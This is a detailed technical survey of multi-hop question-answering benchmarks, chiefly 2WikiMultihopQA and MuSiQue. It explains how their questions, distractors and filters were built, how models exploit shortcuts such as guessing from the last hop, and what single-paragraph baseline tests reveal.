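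This also affects comparisons between benchmarks. Ho and colleagues ran one multi-hop model on both datasets and got an answer F1 of 58.54 on HotpotQA and 40.95 on 2WikiMultihopQA. They concluded that their dataset has more difficult questions. The single-hop BERT model also scored lower on 2WikiMultihopQA. But the filter for 2WikiMultihopQA removed the questions that a single-hop model could solve, while HotpotQA's filter used a model that read all ten paragraphs.

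In *HopWeaver*, five language models judged a sample of 500 questions and rated 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA about equally. They rated 92.8% of 2WikiMultihopQA's compositional questions as truly multi-hop, the same share as for HotpotQA's bridge questions. For comparison questions, the figures were 97.6% for 2WikiMultihopQA and 95.6% for HotpotQA. *HopWeaver* lists 2WikiMultihopQA among "human-annotated" datasets, although a program wrote its questions. The judges considered whether a question draws on several documents, not whether a solver could answer it from just one of the ten paragraphs, so their ratings don't conflict with the single-hop model's results.

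### The evidence task

2WikiMultihopQA includes the triples that the program used to generate each question. Besides answering questions and marking supporting sentences, systems can therefore perform a third task, outputting the triples that lead to the answer. Ho and colleagues introduced this task because marking sentences is a yes-or-no decision for each sentence, which they considered too weak a test of reasoning.

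The 2WikiMultihopQA paper's baseline predicted the relations from the question and then looked for the subject and object of each in the text. Its evidence F1 on the test set was 14.94, compared with 65.26 for supporting sentences. It often found one correct triple but rarely the whole set. Evidence F1 was lowest on inference questions, at 2.85. A question about a paternal grandfather, for example, names only the combined relation, not the two "father" relations the model had to predict.

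To measure human performance, the researchers gave each of 100 test questions to three graduate students, along with the ten paragraphs and a list of possible relations.

| 100 test questions | Answer F1 | Supporting facts F1 | Evidence F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 58.48 | 69.90 | 16.74 | 9.79 |
| Graduate students, average | 82.34 | 92.63 | 75.63 | 66.69 |
| Graduate students, best of three per question | 91.79 | 93.75 | 78.81 | 75.25 |

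An evidence F1 of 75.63 is low for people who had the text in front of them. Ho and colleagues suspect this is mainly because a person can have several names in Wikidata, but the reference triples included only one. In December 2020 they added Wikidata identifiers and a list of aliases to the dataset, along with a new scoring script that uses them.

Models have since improved a lot. On the leaderboard in the project's repository, *2WikiMultihopQA*, a June 2022 model based on BigBird, a language model for long texts, has an evidence F1 of 76.64. This isn't directly comparable to the students' 75.63, which was computed with the old script, without aliases. The highest answer F1 on the list is 90.87, from Beam Retrieval, an August 2023 system that has no evidence score.

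#### What the triples leave out

For a comparison question, the triples contain the facts to compare but not the result. When the question is whether Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins lived longer, the evidence consists of their birth and death dates, June 4, 1879 and April 9, 1945 for Haecker, and September 10, 1875 and May 16, 1945 for Watkins. Answering takes a further step, either computing both ages or noticing that Watkins was born earlier and died later.

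Ho, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *How Well Do Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Models Understand Date Information?*, wrote additional questions for these missing steps. They took questions about dates of birth and death, nearly all from 2WikiMultihopQA, and used templates to ask for each date, each person's age at death, and how two dates or ages compare. A model designed for HotpotQA had an F1 of 96.14 on finding the dates and 76.15 on the original questions. It was right on only 53.08% of the yes/no questions that compare two dates or two ages, which is close to chance.

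This doesn't prove that the model had been guessing on the original questions, since it had never seen questions in the new form. After training on them, it answered all the comparisons correctly. Subtraction was harder. Even after such training, a second model, built for arithmetic over text, scored an F1 of only 35.96 on ages at death, though 94.4% of its answers were exactly right when the dates contained only years.

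A model can also produce a correct triple without being able to use it. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, trained a BigBird model on answers, supporting sentences and triples together. They tested it on altered questions that asked for one step of a chain ("Who is the father of Joan of Valois?") or reversed a comparison ("born first" became "born later"). For the 6,450 questions where the model had output the right triples, it answered only 37.5% of the altered versions correctly.

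Training on triples didn't help with the altered questions. Exact match was 37.09 for a model trained on answers alone and 34.19 for the one trained on all three tasks. Ho and colleagues point out that their model treats triples as a labelling task. It gets a pair of entities and picks the relation between them, without considering the order of the steps. A good evidence score from such a model shows that it can recognise the relevant facts, but not that it used one to reach the next.

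### What the templates cost

2WikiMultihopQA's template questions repeat a few patterns, often in stiff English, while HotpotQA's vary more because many people wrote them. One example, from *ConRAG*, is "Where was the director of film Whispers (1990 Film) born?" The answer is Montreal, the birthplace of Douglas Jackson. The question names both relations, director and place of birth, in an order that a simple program could split into two lookups. The year in the title distinguishes the film from any other film of that name.

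Templates also have an advantage over crowd workers, who write questions with the paragraphs in front of them and tend to reuse the wording, which makes it easy to match a question to the right sentence. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found that this shortcut was common in a sample of HotpotQA but not in 2WikiMultihopQA.

The answers are also less varied. "Yes" or "no" is the answer to 31.2% of the questions, compared with about 6% in HotpotQA. Another 16.9% of answers are dates, 13.5% are films and 11.7% are people. A score averaged over all four question types therefore depends heavily on yes/no questions.

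The position of the supporting facts is also predictable. When an object's name occurs several times in a summary, the program takes the first sentence that contains it as the supporting fact. Wikipedia summaries also tend to open with dates of birth and death, nationality and profession, which many of the templates ask about. Ho and colleagues found that supporting facts are in the first sentence of a paragraph more often in 2WikiMultihopQA than in HotpotQA, and that the tendency is strongest in comparison questions.

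To see whether models rely on this, they added one or two sentences to each paragraph without changing the answer. Some were unrelated to the paragraph and others were bland remarks such as "#Name is a nice film", with the title filled in. For a model trained only on answers, one unrelated sentence lowered exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA by 13.4%, and the worst combination of two sentences lowered it by 19.0%. On a small sample of HotpotQA, none of the additions lowered it by more than about 4%. Training on triples as well as answers did help here, reducing the drop from one unrelated sentence on 2WikiMultihopQA to 7.7%.

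The most serious problem is that the text may not state the relation recorded in the database. The program checks only that the object's name appears in the subject's summary. For instance, Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as the husband of Rakel Dink, whose summary describes her as a "Turkish Armenian human rights activist and head of the Hrant Dink Foundation". The summary passes the check because it contains his name, but it doesn't say that they were married.

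Ho and colleagues removed many such cases with automatic rules, and checked by hand those where subject and object had similar names. They then read 100 random training questions and found a mismatch in 8, so the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. They consider these questions unanswerable from the text and think this may be why the students' best answers reached only 91.79 F1, compared with 98.77 for HotpotQA. A model could still get full marks on the Dink question by guessing from the shared surname, although the text doesn't contain the fact needed to answer it.

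*ConRAG* searched for the name of the bridge entity in each compositional and inference question in the dev set and found it in both gold paragraphs in all but 95 (1.4%) of 6,785 cases. This suggests that better name matching would fix few of the mismatches. Ho and colleagues planned instead to look for phrases that express the relation, such as "son of" or "his mother" for a triple about someone's mother.

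## MuSiQue: questions composed from single-hop questions

The makers of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA ran a model on finished questions and kept the ones it failed for testing. Trivedi and colleagues moved this check to an earlier stage. For MuSiQue, they collected simple questions from existing datasets, looked for pairs in which a model could not answer the second question without the answer to the first, and joined such pairs into questions of two to four hops. (The name stands for "multihop questions via single-hop question composition".)

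### When guessing pays better than reasoning

MuSiQue's design is based on a calculation. Suppose a system answers each sub-question correctly with probability p once it has the earlier answers. If its successes are independent, it completes all k hops with probability at most p^k, so every extra hop lowers its chances. It could instead guess the answer from the last sub-question alone, with probability r of being right. Because this skips the earlier hops, r doesn't depend on how many there are.

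If p = 0.8 and r = 0.5, doing every hop succeeds with probability 0.64 on two-hop questions, 0.51 on three-hop questions and 0.41 on four-hop questions, while guessing succeeds half the time on all of them. Guessing is almost as good at three hops and better at four. With r = 0.5, doing all four hops beats guessing only if p is above 0.84. Making questions longer can therefore make guessing the better method. Trivedi and colleagues wanted questions for which r is far below p and, in particular, r < p^k.

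One HotpotQA question used as an example in the MuSiQue paper has a very high r, for the same reason as the bonobo question. It asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* (Kurt Vonnegut), and only one person in the supplied paragraphs is best known for a satirical novel. If the paragraphs mentioned three authors and the novel each is best known for, a reader who skipped the first hop would have to choose among three novels.

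Two of the systems that Trivedi and colleagues trained on MuSiQue behave much as the calculation predicts. One splits the question into sub-questions and answers them in order. The other, an end-to-end model, reads the question and all the paragraphs at once and outputs an answer.

| Hops | p^k for p = 0.8 | r | Step-by-step system, F1 | End-to-end model, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 57.9 | about 42 |
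| 3 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 47.9 | about 42 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 28.1 | about 42 |

The step-by-step scores are close to p^k for a p between 0.73 and 0.78, but F1 is not a probability. The end-to-end model's score doesn't fall as the questions get longer, and at four hops it is well ahead of the step-by-step score. The flat score could have other causes, such as longer questions ending in easier sub-questions, but a model that mostly answers the last sub-question would score like this, so MuSiQue probably reduces r without removing the incentive to guess.

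### The MuSiQue condition

Trivedi and colleagues treat a question as a small graph. Each sub-question is a node, and an arrow runs from q_j to q_i if q_i contains the answer to q_j. They then train a strong question-answering model M and require two things of it:

M(q_i with a_j masked; C) ≠ a_i, for every arrow from q_j to q_i

M(q_i; no text) ≠ a_i, for every sub-question q_i

Here a_i is the correct answer to q_i, and C is the list of supplied paragraphs. In words, the model must fail to answer any sub-question when the earlier answer is hidden, even when given all the paragraphs. It must also fail to answer any sub-question without the paragraphs.

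One two-hop question is who succeeded the first President of Namibia. The sub-questions are "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). For the first line of the condition, M gets "Who succeeded ___?" and the paragraphs. If Pohamba is the only successor they mention, M will answer correctly and the question fails the condition. For the second line, M has to answer each sub-question from memory, and the question fails if either answer is correct.

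Both lines apply to the sub-questions, so they don't cover how a worker later words the full question. They also depend on the model used, so a question that meets the condition for one model may fail it for another.

### The pool of simple questions

The construction has eight steps. The researchers first gathered single-hop questions from five datasets built on English Wikipedia: SQuAD, Natural Questions, the English part of MLQA, T-REx and Zero Shot RE. Each question comes with an answer and a paragraph that contains the answer.

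Faults add up when single-hop questions are joined, so if 5% of the pool were faulty, nearly a fifth of the four-hop questions would contain a fault. To remove likely errors, the researchers ran five trained models on the pool and dropped every question on which all five scored an F1 of 0. They also dropped questions whose answer doesn't appear in the paragraph, and paragraphs of fewer than 20 or more than 300 words.

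MuSiQue's first step keeps the single-hop questions that at least one model can partly answer, which is the opposite of how HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA chose their test questions. A MuSiQue question should therefore be hard because of how its parts are joined, not because one part is obscure. But the check is lenient, since a question passes if one model's answer shares a single word with the reference.

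More than a third of the pool's questions come from database facts, as in 2WikiMultihopQA. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) found that 2,304 of the 6,404 sub-questions in MuSiQue's dev set are in a shorthand such as "Green ≫ performer", which stands for "Who is the performer of Green?". The paper also used a language model to judge whether the gold paragraph answers its sub-question, for the 3,275 cases in which a search had found that paragraph. The model judged that it does in 81.7% of them. Some of the rejections may be the model's mistakes, but it would also reject a paragraph that mentions both names without stating the relation, like the one on Rakel Dink in 2WikiMultihopQA.

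### Joining questions into pairs

In the second step, a program looked for pairs of questions linked by a bridge entity, meaning that the answer to the first question was a named entity mentioned in the second. The second answer could not appear in the first question, and the two questions had to have different supporting paragraphs.

The same name can refer to different things, so the program kept a pair only if a tagging tool gave both mentions the same entity type, a Wikipedia search returned the same top result for both, and a model that links names to Wikipedia articles matched both to the same article. Crowd workers later checked the remaining pairs and rejected about 8%.

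Some links are still hard to trace in the text. *ConRAG* took the 2,066 dev questions that form a simple chain and searched for each bridge entity's name in the two paragraphs it should connect. The name was missing from at least one paragraph for 189 of 3,126 bridges (6%), compared with 1.4% in 2WikiMultihopQA. The higher rate makes sense because MuSiQue joins questions by different writers, and a question can use a different name for its subject than the paragraph does.

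### The disconnection filter

The third step applies the MuSiQue condition. For M, the researchers used Longformer-Large, a language model for long texts. They trained two copies with different random seeds for each of five splits of the data, so that no copy answered a question from its own training data.

The two models tried to answer the first question of each pair with no paragraph. Questions passed if the models' answers had an average F1 below 0.5, and 74.5% passed.

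The program masked the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first question, in the second question of each pair. The models got the masked question, its gold paragraph and nine distractors, and had to give an answer and name the supporting paragraph. The question passed if the average answer F1 was 0.25 or less. It also passed with an average answer F1 of up to 0.75 if the average F1 for the supporting paragraph was below 1. Only 26.5% of the questions passed.

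MuSiQue keeps a pair only if both of its questions pass. Because the models read distractors before anyone writes a multi-hop question, this checks for the kind of shortcut that HotpotQA's workers couldn't see.

In practice, the filter is looser than the condition. If one model answers the masked question perfectly and the other gets it completely wrong, the average is 0.5, and the question still passes as long as either model makes a mistake about the supporting paragraph. Trivedi and colleagues chose the thresholds by reading a few predictions in each range, and describe them as a trade-off between the dataset's size and how much guessing it allows.

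The filter also doesn't fully enforce the condition that no sub-question may be answerable from memory, because the researchers tested only the first question of each pair. In a chain of four, the first three sub-questions each come first in some pair, so they were tested. The last sub-question, whose answer is also the answer to the whole question, may not have been.

### Six graph shapes

In the fourth step, the program joined the surviving pairs into larger graphs with up to four sub-questions. Three of the six graph shapes are simple chains, and in the other three, two separate lines of lookups meet. *ConRAG* reports the number of chains in the dev set, and the other counts can be calculated from it.

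| Shape | The question asks for | Intermediate answers → final answer | Dev questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops, chain | the successor of Namibia's first President | Sam Nujoma → Hifikepunye Pohamba | 1,252 |
| Three hops, chain | the currency used where Billy Giles died | Belfast → Northern Ireland → pound sterling | 568 |
| Three hops, two lines meet at the end | when the business that gave McDonaldization its name first opened in Horndean's country | McDonald's and England → 1974 | 192 |
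| Four hops, chain | when Napoleon occupied a certain city | Marie Antoinette → Maria Theresa → Vienna → 1805 | 246 |
| Four hops, two lines meet at the third hop | the number of Germans in a former colony of Prazeres's country on Aruba's continent | South America and Portugal → Brazil → 5 million | 159 with the next shape |
| Four hops, two lines meet at the end | when the captors of Malakoff came to the region around Philipsburg | Saint Martin → Caribbean, and French → 1625 | see above |

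The program limited each simple question to 10 words or word pieces and set a similar limit on total length. It used the same bridge entity in at most 25 multi-hop questions and the same simple question in at most 100. It dropped any question that was entirely contained in a longer one.

The Napoleon question describes its city as the place where the mother of the woman who brought the Louis XVI style to court died. A reader has to solve it from the inside out:

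1. Who brought Louis XVI style to the court? Marie Antoinette.
2. Who was the mother of Marie Antoinette? Maria Theresa.
3. In what city did Maria Theresa die? Vienna.
4. When did Napoleon occupy Vienna? 1805.

With the earlier answers masked, the last three become "Who was the mother of ___?", "In what city did ___ die?" and "When did Napoleon occupy ___?". The first two of these fit almost anyone, so a model can only guess. The third is easier because it still contains Napoleon's name. If only one of the 20 paragraphs gives a date for a Napoleonic occupation, a reader can find 1805 without knowing anything about Marie Antoinette. The filter should have removed such cases, but it used a different set of distractors from the one that readers eventually got. (Napoleon's army also took Vienna in 1809, so the supplied paragraph decides which date counts as correct.)

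Some listed hops are unnecessary. A reader who knows that Billy Giles died in Belfast can name the currency used there without first establishing that Belfast is in Northern Ireland. The masked test hides only the answer to the immediately preceding step, so it doesn't show whether a reader could skip a step by using an earlier answer.

MuSiQue has no comparison questions, because none of the six shapes compares two values, and no yes/no questions, because every answer is a piece of text from a paragraph. It therefore has none of the questions for which a coin toss gives r = 0.5. It also doesn't test whether a system can compare dates, count or do arithmetic, which some HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA questions require. It has no intersection questions like HotpotQA's, in which a reader can start from any of the conditions. The colony question comes closest, but the reader has to work out both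 the continent and the governing country before using them together.

### Splits without shared parts

The fifth step divides the questions into training, dev and test sets. Because the program reuses simple questions, a random division would put many of them in more than one set. MuSiQue's 24,814 questions have only 4,132 different final answers, an average of six questions per answer. Trivedi and colleagues counted two multi-hop questions as overlapping if they shared a simple question, the answer to a simple question, or a paragraph. They then chose a training set that has no overlap with the dev and test sets, and kept the overlap between dev and test small.

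| Split | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 14,376 | 4,387 | 1,175 | 19,938 |
| Dev | 1,252 | 760 | 405 | 2,417 |
| Test | 1,271 | 763 | 425 | 2,459 |

Long questions are much more common in MuSiQue's dev set than in its training set. Four-hop questions make up 17% of the dev set and 6% of the training set, while two-hop questions make up 52% of the dev set and 72% of the training set.

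To measure the effects of the splits and the disconnection filter, Trivedi and colleagues built two other versions of the dataset. One omits the filter, and the other keeps it but splits the questions at random. They used training sets of the same size and compared three models. The one-paragraph model picks a single paragraph and answers from it, so it can't combine facts from two. The context-only model receives the paragraphs without the question. The end-to-end model receives the question and all the paragraphs.

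| Version | One-paragraph model, F1 | Context-only model, F1 | End-to-end model, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue as published | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| Without the disconnection filter | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| With a random split | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |

Without the filter, a model that read all 20 paragraphs scored only 1.4 points higher than one that read a single paragraph. The single-paragraph score of 59.2 is close to what the same kind of model gets on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. The comparison with the published version is imperfect because a language model worded the unfiltered questions, while people worded the published ones.

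The random split had an even larger effect. A model that never saw the question scored 69.5, presumably because it had learned in training which names and dates tend to be answers. The one-paragraph model scored 85.1 even though every question had passed the filter, so the filter can't prevent shortcuts when training and test questions share sub-questions. On the published version, the end-to-end model, which read all the paragraphs, scored 10.3 points higher than the one-paragraph model, which still got three quarters of its score.

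The protection applies only within MuSiQue. A system trained on SQuAD or Natural Questions may have seen some of the dev and test sub-questions and their answers. Trivedi and colleagues warn about this in their code repository and list the affected questions so that others can exclude them from training.

### Distractors that look like evidence

In the sixth step, each question gets its 20 paragraphs. To find the distractors, the program joins the sub-questions, removes the intermediate answers and searches for paragraphs with similar words. For the Napoleon question, the search text would contain "Louis XVI style", "mother", "city", "die" and "Napoleon occupy", but not "Marie Antoinette" or "Vienna".

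HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA ran such searches over all of Wikipedia. MuSiQue searched only paragraphs that belong to simple questions in its own pool, so every distractor could serve as evidence for another question. Trivedi and colleagues compared both sources, each with 10 and 20 paragraphs per question. The support score in the table is the F1 for identifying the gold paragraphs.

| Paragraphs | Source of distractors | One-paragraph model, answer F1 | Context-only model, support F1 | End-to-end model, answer F1 |
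|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | all of Wikipedia | 42.5 | 77.7 | 57.2 |
| 10 | MuSiQue's pool | 28.0 | 34.6 | 54.1 |
| 20 | all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 66.4 | 50.3 |
| 20 | MuSiQue's pool | 32.0 | 0.0 | 42.3 |

In the context-only column, a model that wasn't given the question could still pick out the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4 when the distractors came from all of Wikipedia. These paragraphs must differ from ordinary Wikipedia text, perhaps because they come from datasets whose makers had already selected text to ask about. With distractors from the same pool, both the difference and the score disappear. Any benchmark that takes its questions from one source and its distractors from another can have the same problem.

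Trivedi and colleagues conclude that using 20 paragraphs instead of 10 makes the dataset harder and less open to shortcuts. This holds for the end-to-end model and for recognising the gold paragraphs. But with distractors from the pool, the one-paragraph model did slightly better with 20 paragraphs (32.0) than with 10 (28.0), so adding paragraphs does not reduce every shortcut.

### The crowd workers' wording

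In the seventh step, crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk turned each graph into a natural question. They saw the sub-questions, the links between them and their paragraphs. They first checked that each bridge entity was the same in both sub-questions it linked, and if it wasn't, the researchers discarded the question. Otherwise, the worker wrote one question that used information from every sub-question and had the same answer as the last sub-question. The instructions encouraged workers to keep questions short and leave steps implied, and allowed them to split a question into two sentences.

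The researchers chose 17 workers from 100 who each completed a trial of 20 examples. They collected the questions in nine batches, read 10 to 20 examples from every worker after each batch, and sent feedback by email. Workers earned 25 cents for a two-hop question, 40 for three hops and 60 for four, which came to about $15 an hour. The collection cost about $11,000. HotpotQA, by contrast, had paid bonuses that rewarded workers for writing many questions quickly.

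Workers had much less freedom than in HotpotQA, since the facts, their order and the answer were all fixed, but their wording could still make a hop unnecessary. *ConRAG* prints a four-hop question that asks in which German state a preacher gave a sermon on Marian devotion a month before his death. The question describes him as "the German priest, who wanted Jean Hengen's religious denomination to reform". The intended chain goes from Hengen to the Catholic Church, then to Martin Luther, to Wittenberg and finally to Saxony-Anhalt. The sub-questions don't mention a German priest, and with that description a reader can think of Luther without finding out what Hengen's religion was. The filter had tested the sub-questions, and no later step removed finished questions with this problem.

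### Unanswerable twins: MuSiQue-Full

The eighth step pairs every question with a second version that has the same wording but cannot be answered from the supplied text. The program picks one sub-question at random and builds a new list of 20 paragraphs, none of which contains the answer to that sub-question. Trivedi and colleagues call the original set MuSiQue-Ans and the paired set, which has about 50,000 entries, MuSiQue-Full.

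If the program picks the second sub-question of the Napoleon example, no paragraph may mention Maria Theresa, which breaks the chain between Marie Antoinette and Vienna. A paragraph about Napoleon's occupation of Vienna in 1805 can stay. A system that looks only for an occupation by Napoleon will answer "1805" in both versions, while one that follows the chain should detect the missing link and report that the text doesn't contain the answer.

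A system gets one score for the two versions of a question. The score is zero if the system misjudges whether either version is answerable. Otherwise it is the system's answer F1 on the answerable version.

| Model | MuSiQue-Ans, answer F1 on test set | MuSiQue-Full, paired score on test set |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 40.7 | 24.0 |
| Select paragraphs, then answer | 52.3 | 34.8 |
| Step by step | 49.0 | 32.2 |
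| One paragraph only | 35.7 | 2.3 |

The one-paragraph model falls from 35.7 points on MuSiQue-Ans to 2.3, and the other three lose about 17 points each. Part of the drop comes from the strict scoring. A system that always predicts that the question is answerable scores zero on every pair, even if all its answers are right. The one-paragraph model also has little basis for judging answerability, because a missing fact would usually be in a paragraph it hasn't read. Its low score therefore doesn't mean that all of its points on MuSiQue-Ans came from shortcuts.

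To check the labels, one of the researchers read 50 random entries from MuSiQue-Full and judged whether the text answered each question. These judgments matched the labels in 45 cases. If 10% of all labels were wrong, up to a fifth of the pairs could contain an error, and a system that judged both entries in such a pair correctly would score zero on it.

MuSiQue-Full is better protected against shortcuts than the answerable-only set, but *ConRAG* and *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026), a paper on splitting questions for search, didn't use it. Both ran their experiments on the 2,417 answerable dev questions or a sample of them, where a system that guesses from the last hop is not penalized for missing evidence.

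### Checks on the finished questions

Trivedi and colleagues had three crowd workers answer each of 125 MuSiQue-Ans questions, with tools to search and sort the 20 paragraphs. The answer most workers gave scored an F1 of 78.0 against the reference, and their choice of supporting paragraphs scored 93.9. Taking the best of the three answers for each question raises the answer score to 88.6. The best model the researchers trained reached 49.8 on the dev set, about 28 points below the human score of 78.0.

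Workers agreed with each other more than with the reference answers. One worker's answer had an F1 of 84.1 when scored against the other two workers' answers. Some reference answers may be wrong or oddly worded, which would fit with MuSiQue taking its answers from five other datasets. But part of the difference comes from the scoring method, because an answer has more chances to match when it is compared with two answers instead of one.

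Because the data includes the answers to the sub-questions, Trivedi and colleagues could also test how much of the difficulty lies in splitting the question. When they gave the step-by-step system the correct sub-questions instead of letting it write its own, its answer F1 rose by 9.4 points but remained almost 20 points below the human score. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in answering the sub-questions correctly in sequence, as the p^k calculation suggests.

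### A filter tied to the models of 2021

Whether a question meets the MuSiQue condition depends on the model M, which was Longformer-Large. To test how stable the results were, the researchers retrained the filter models, this time on MuSiQue's own training questions, and repeated the filter on the dev set. The filter again passed 79.0% of the masked second questions and 87.7% of the first questions, which the models had to answer without text.

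This is a large improvement on the original pool, where only 26.5% of the masked questions had passed. But about one in five of the dev set's masked questions still failed, although only the model's training data had changed. A four-hop chain has three masked questions. If they failed independently, only about half of such chains (0.79³ = 0.49) would pass at every link. One failed link is enough for a shortcut, because a reader can skip everything before it.

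Trivedi and colleagues also tested whether the filter had merely selected questions that are hard for transformers, the family of models that includes Longformer. They ran the older recurrent network from the HotpotQA paper on MuSiQue, and it got an F1 of 13.6, far below the transformers. The questions are therefore hard for at least one other kind of model. This result doesn't show how hard they are for stronger models. Replacing Longformer with T5-large, another language model, in the system that selects paragraphs before answering raised its answer F1 by 6.1 points.

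Current models are much stronger than either. Given only the question, a model scored an F1 of 4.6 on MuSiQue in 2021, while Kim and colleagues got 37.6 from GPT-5 on a sample of 1,000 dev questions. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) removed the evidence for one hop at a time from 790 MuSiQue questions, and three models from 2026 lost on average only 27.4% of the answers they had previously got right. With one of these models as M, the filter would probably reject many questions that Longformer-Large let through.

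## Tests with models that see only part of the input

To test whether questions require combining texts, researchers build a model that cannot combine them and measure how well it answers. If it repeatedly answers a question correctly, that question doesn't require combining texts. These tests began on HotpotQA in 2019, and Trivedi and colleagues later used a one-paragraph model to check MuSiQue.

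Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, list the usual steps for this kind of test. The researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from every training and test example, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and tests it on the reduced test set. Without retraining, a model may fail on partial examples only because it was trained on complete ones.

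The resulting score is closer to an average of r, the probability in MuSiQue's calculation that a guess from the last sub-question succeeds, than to the share of questions with a shortcut. For example, if two of the ten paragraphs in the Lomako example described an animal with a former name, a model that chose between them at random would be right half the time.

All the models in these tests date from 2019 to 2021 and are far weaker than current language models, so their scores are out of date. But the questions and paragraphs haven't changed, so any shortcut that a 2019 model could find is still available to a newer one.

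### One sentence at a time

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, built models that score each sentence separately. The simpler one turns sentence i and the question into lists of numbers, h_i and h_q, and computes

score_i = h_iᵀ W h_q,

where W is a table of weights learned in training. No other sentence appears in the formula, so the model cannot use a fact from one sentence to choose another. It picks the sentence with the highest score, and the choice counts as correct if that sentence contains the answer. A stronger version first compares the question with the sentence word by word.

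| Benchmark | Random sentence | Simple model | Word-by-word model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5.4% | 45.4% | 57.2% |
| WikiHop | 6.5% | 60.9% | 66.1% |
| SQuAD | 22.1% | 70.0% | 88.0% |

SQuAD gives a rough upper bound, since most of its questions can be answered from a single sentence. On HotpotQA and WikiHop, the word-by-word model found the sentence containing the answer for more than half of the questions.

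One HotpotQA question asks for the city where the hotel company of the Oberoi family has its head office. The intended reasoning is to identify the company as the Oberoi Group, then find that its head office is in Delhi. But the sentence that names Delhi also contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find the answer by matching words.

Locating a sentence is easier than answering. Chen and Durrett point out that some sentences contain several plausible answers, and choosing among them may require the other paragraph, so 57.2% probably overstates what such a model could answer. They also remark that a standard model reading the full text did worse than their sentence model, with an F1 of 56.46. But the standard model had to produce the answer, not just point to a sentence, so the two numbers can't be compared directly.

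### Answer options without any text

Chen and Durrett also tested a model that saw only the question and a list of possible answers. On WikiHop, a multiple-choice benchmark, it chose correctly 59.7% of the time. Three published systems that also read the documents scored 56.0%, 62.8% and 64.8%.

The answer options explain much of this. When a WikiHop question asks for a person's employer and only one option is an organisation, a model can pick the answer by its type alone.

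HotpotQA has no answer options, so Chen and Durrett made a multiple-choice version by adding nine random entities from the paragraphs to each correct answer. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. A model that did not see the paragraphs was right 68.0% of the time, and two models that read them reached only 68.8% and 70.0%. Adding more options lowered all the scores, but the model without the paragraphs still did about as well as the others.

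The 68.0% score is weak evidence about HotpotQA in its usual form, where a model has to find the answer without a list of options. Chen and Durrett also acknowledge that random entities are easy to rule out as wrong options. They recommend having models mark the answer in the text, as in the original HotpotQA task. A model trained this way and then restricted to the ten options scored 76.0%, six points more than the same model trained on the options.

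### One paragraph at a time

In the best-known test of this kind, Min and colleagues used BERT to read each of the ten paragraphs supplied with a HotpotQA question separately. For each paragraph, the model produces a candidate answer and four scores, which correspond to the answer being in the text, the answer being "yes", the answer being "no", and the paragraph having no answer. The model then takes its answer from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score. During training, the target for that score is 0 for the paragraph that contains the answer and 1 for the others.

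On the Lomako question, such a model would find no former name in the paragraph on the forest reserve and give it a high "no answer here" score. It would give the bonobo paragraph a low one, because that paragraph contains "formerly called". The model compares scores across paragraphs, but it doesn't use facts from one paragraph when it reads another.

This model had an F1 of 67.08 on the development set. On the HotpotQA leaderboard of March 4, 2019, the best system in the distractor setting had 69.76, and the baseline of Yang and colleagues had 58.99. The comparison is approximate because the leaderboard uses the hidden test set. It also partly reflects the advantage of BERT over older networks, since a one-paragraph model built on BERT could beat a multi-paragraph model without it. However, some of the systems just above it also used BERT, and reading several paragraphs together gained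 them less than three points.

Min and colleagues then cut each question to five words, starting from the question word. The Lomako question becomes "What is the former name", which mentions neither the reserve nor an animal. F1 fell by only 15 points, to 52.13. For many questions, then, knowing roughly what kind of answer to look for is enough to find it among ten paragraphs.

The model did much worse on comparison questions. Min and colleagues sorted these by rule, according to whether one paragraph can settle them.

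| Comparison question | Example | Share | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always needs both paragraphs | Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively? | 45% | 54.46 |
| May need both, depending on the facts | Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines? | 36% | 56.16 |
| Needs only one | Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers? | 17% | 70.54 |

In the magazine question, a reader who learns that one of the two isn't a magazine can answer "no" without looking up the other. If the first one is a magazine, the reader has to check the second. The rules could not classify the remaining 2%.

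Most comparison questions have two possible answers, so scores of 54 and 56 are close to guessing. The model averaged about 58 over all three groups of comparison questions. Comparisons make up a fifth of the development set, so the model must have scored about 69 on bridge questions to reach 67.08 overall. It therefore found shortcuts mostly in bridge questions, which are meant to test whether a system can follow a chain.

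The model did much worse in the open-domain setting, with an F1 of 38.40 when it was given ten paragraphs from a word-matching search. Fetching 500 paragraphs raised this only to 39.12, because the search often missed the gold paragraphs. When Min and colleagues added the gold paragraphs to the 500, F1 rose to 53.12, even though the model still read the paragraphs one by one. The low open-domain scores come largely from the search, so they don't show that the questions need two hops when the gold paragraphs are available.

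### The same test on 2WikiMultihopQA

Ho and colleagues ran a single-paragraph BERT on HotpotQA and on their own benchmark, 2WikiMultihopQA. It scored 64.6 on HotpotQA, a little below the result of Min and colleagues, and 55.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Ho and colleagues took the 8.7-point difference as evidence that many 2WikiMultihopQA questions require multi-hop reasoning.

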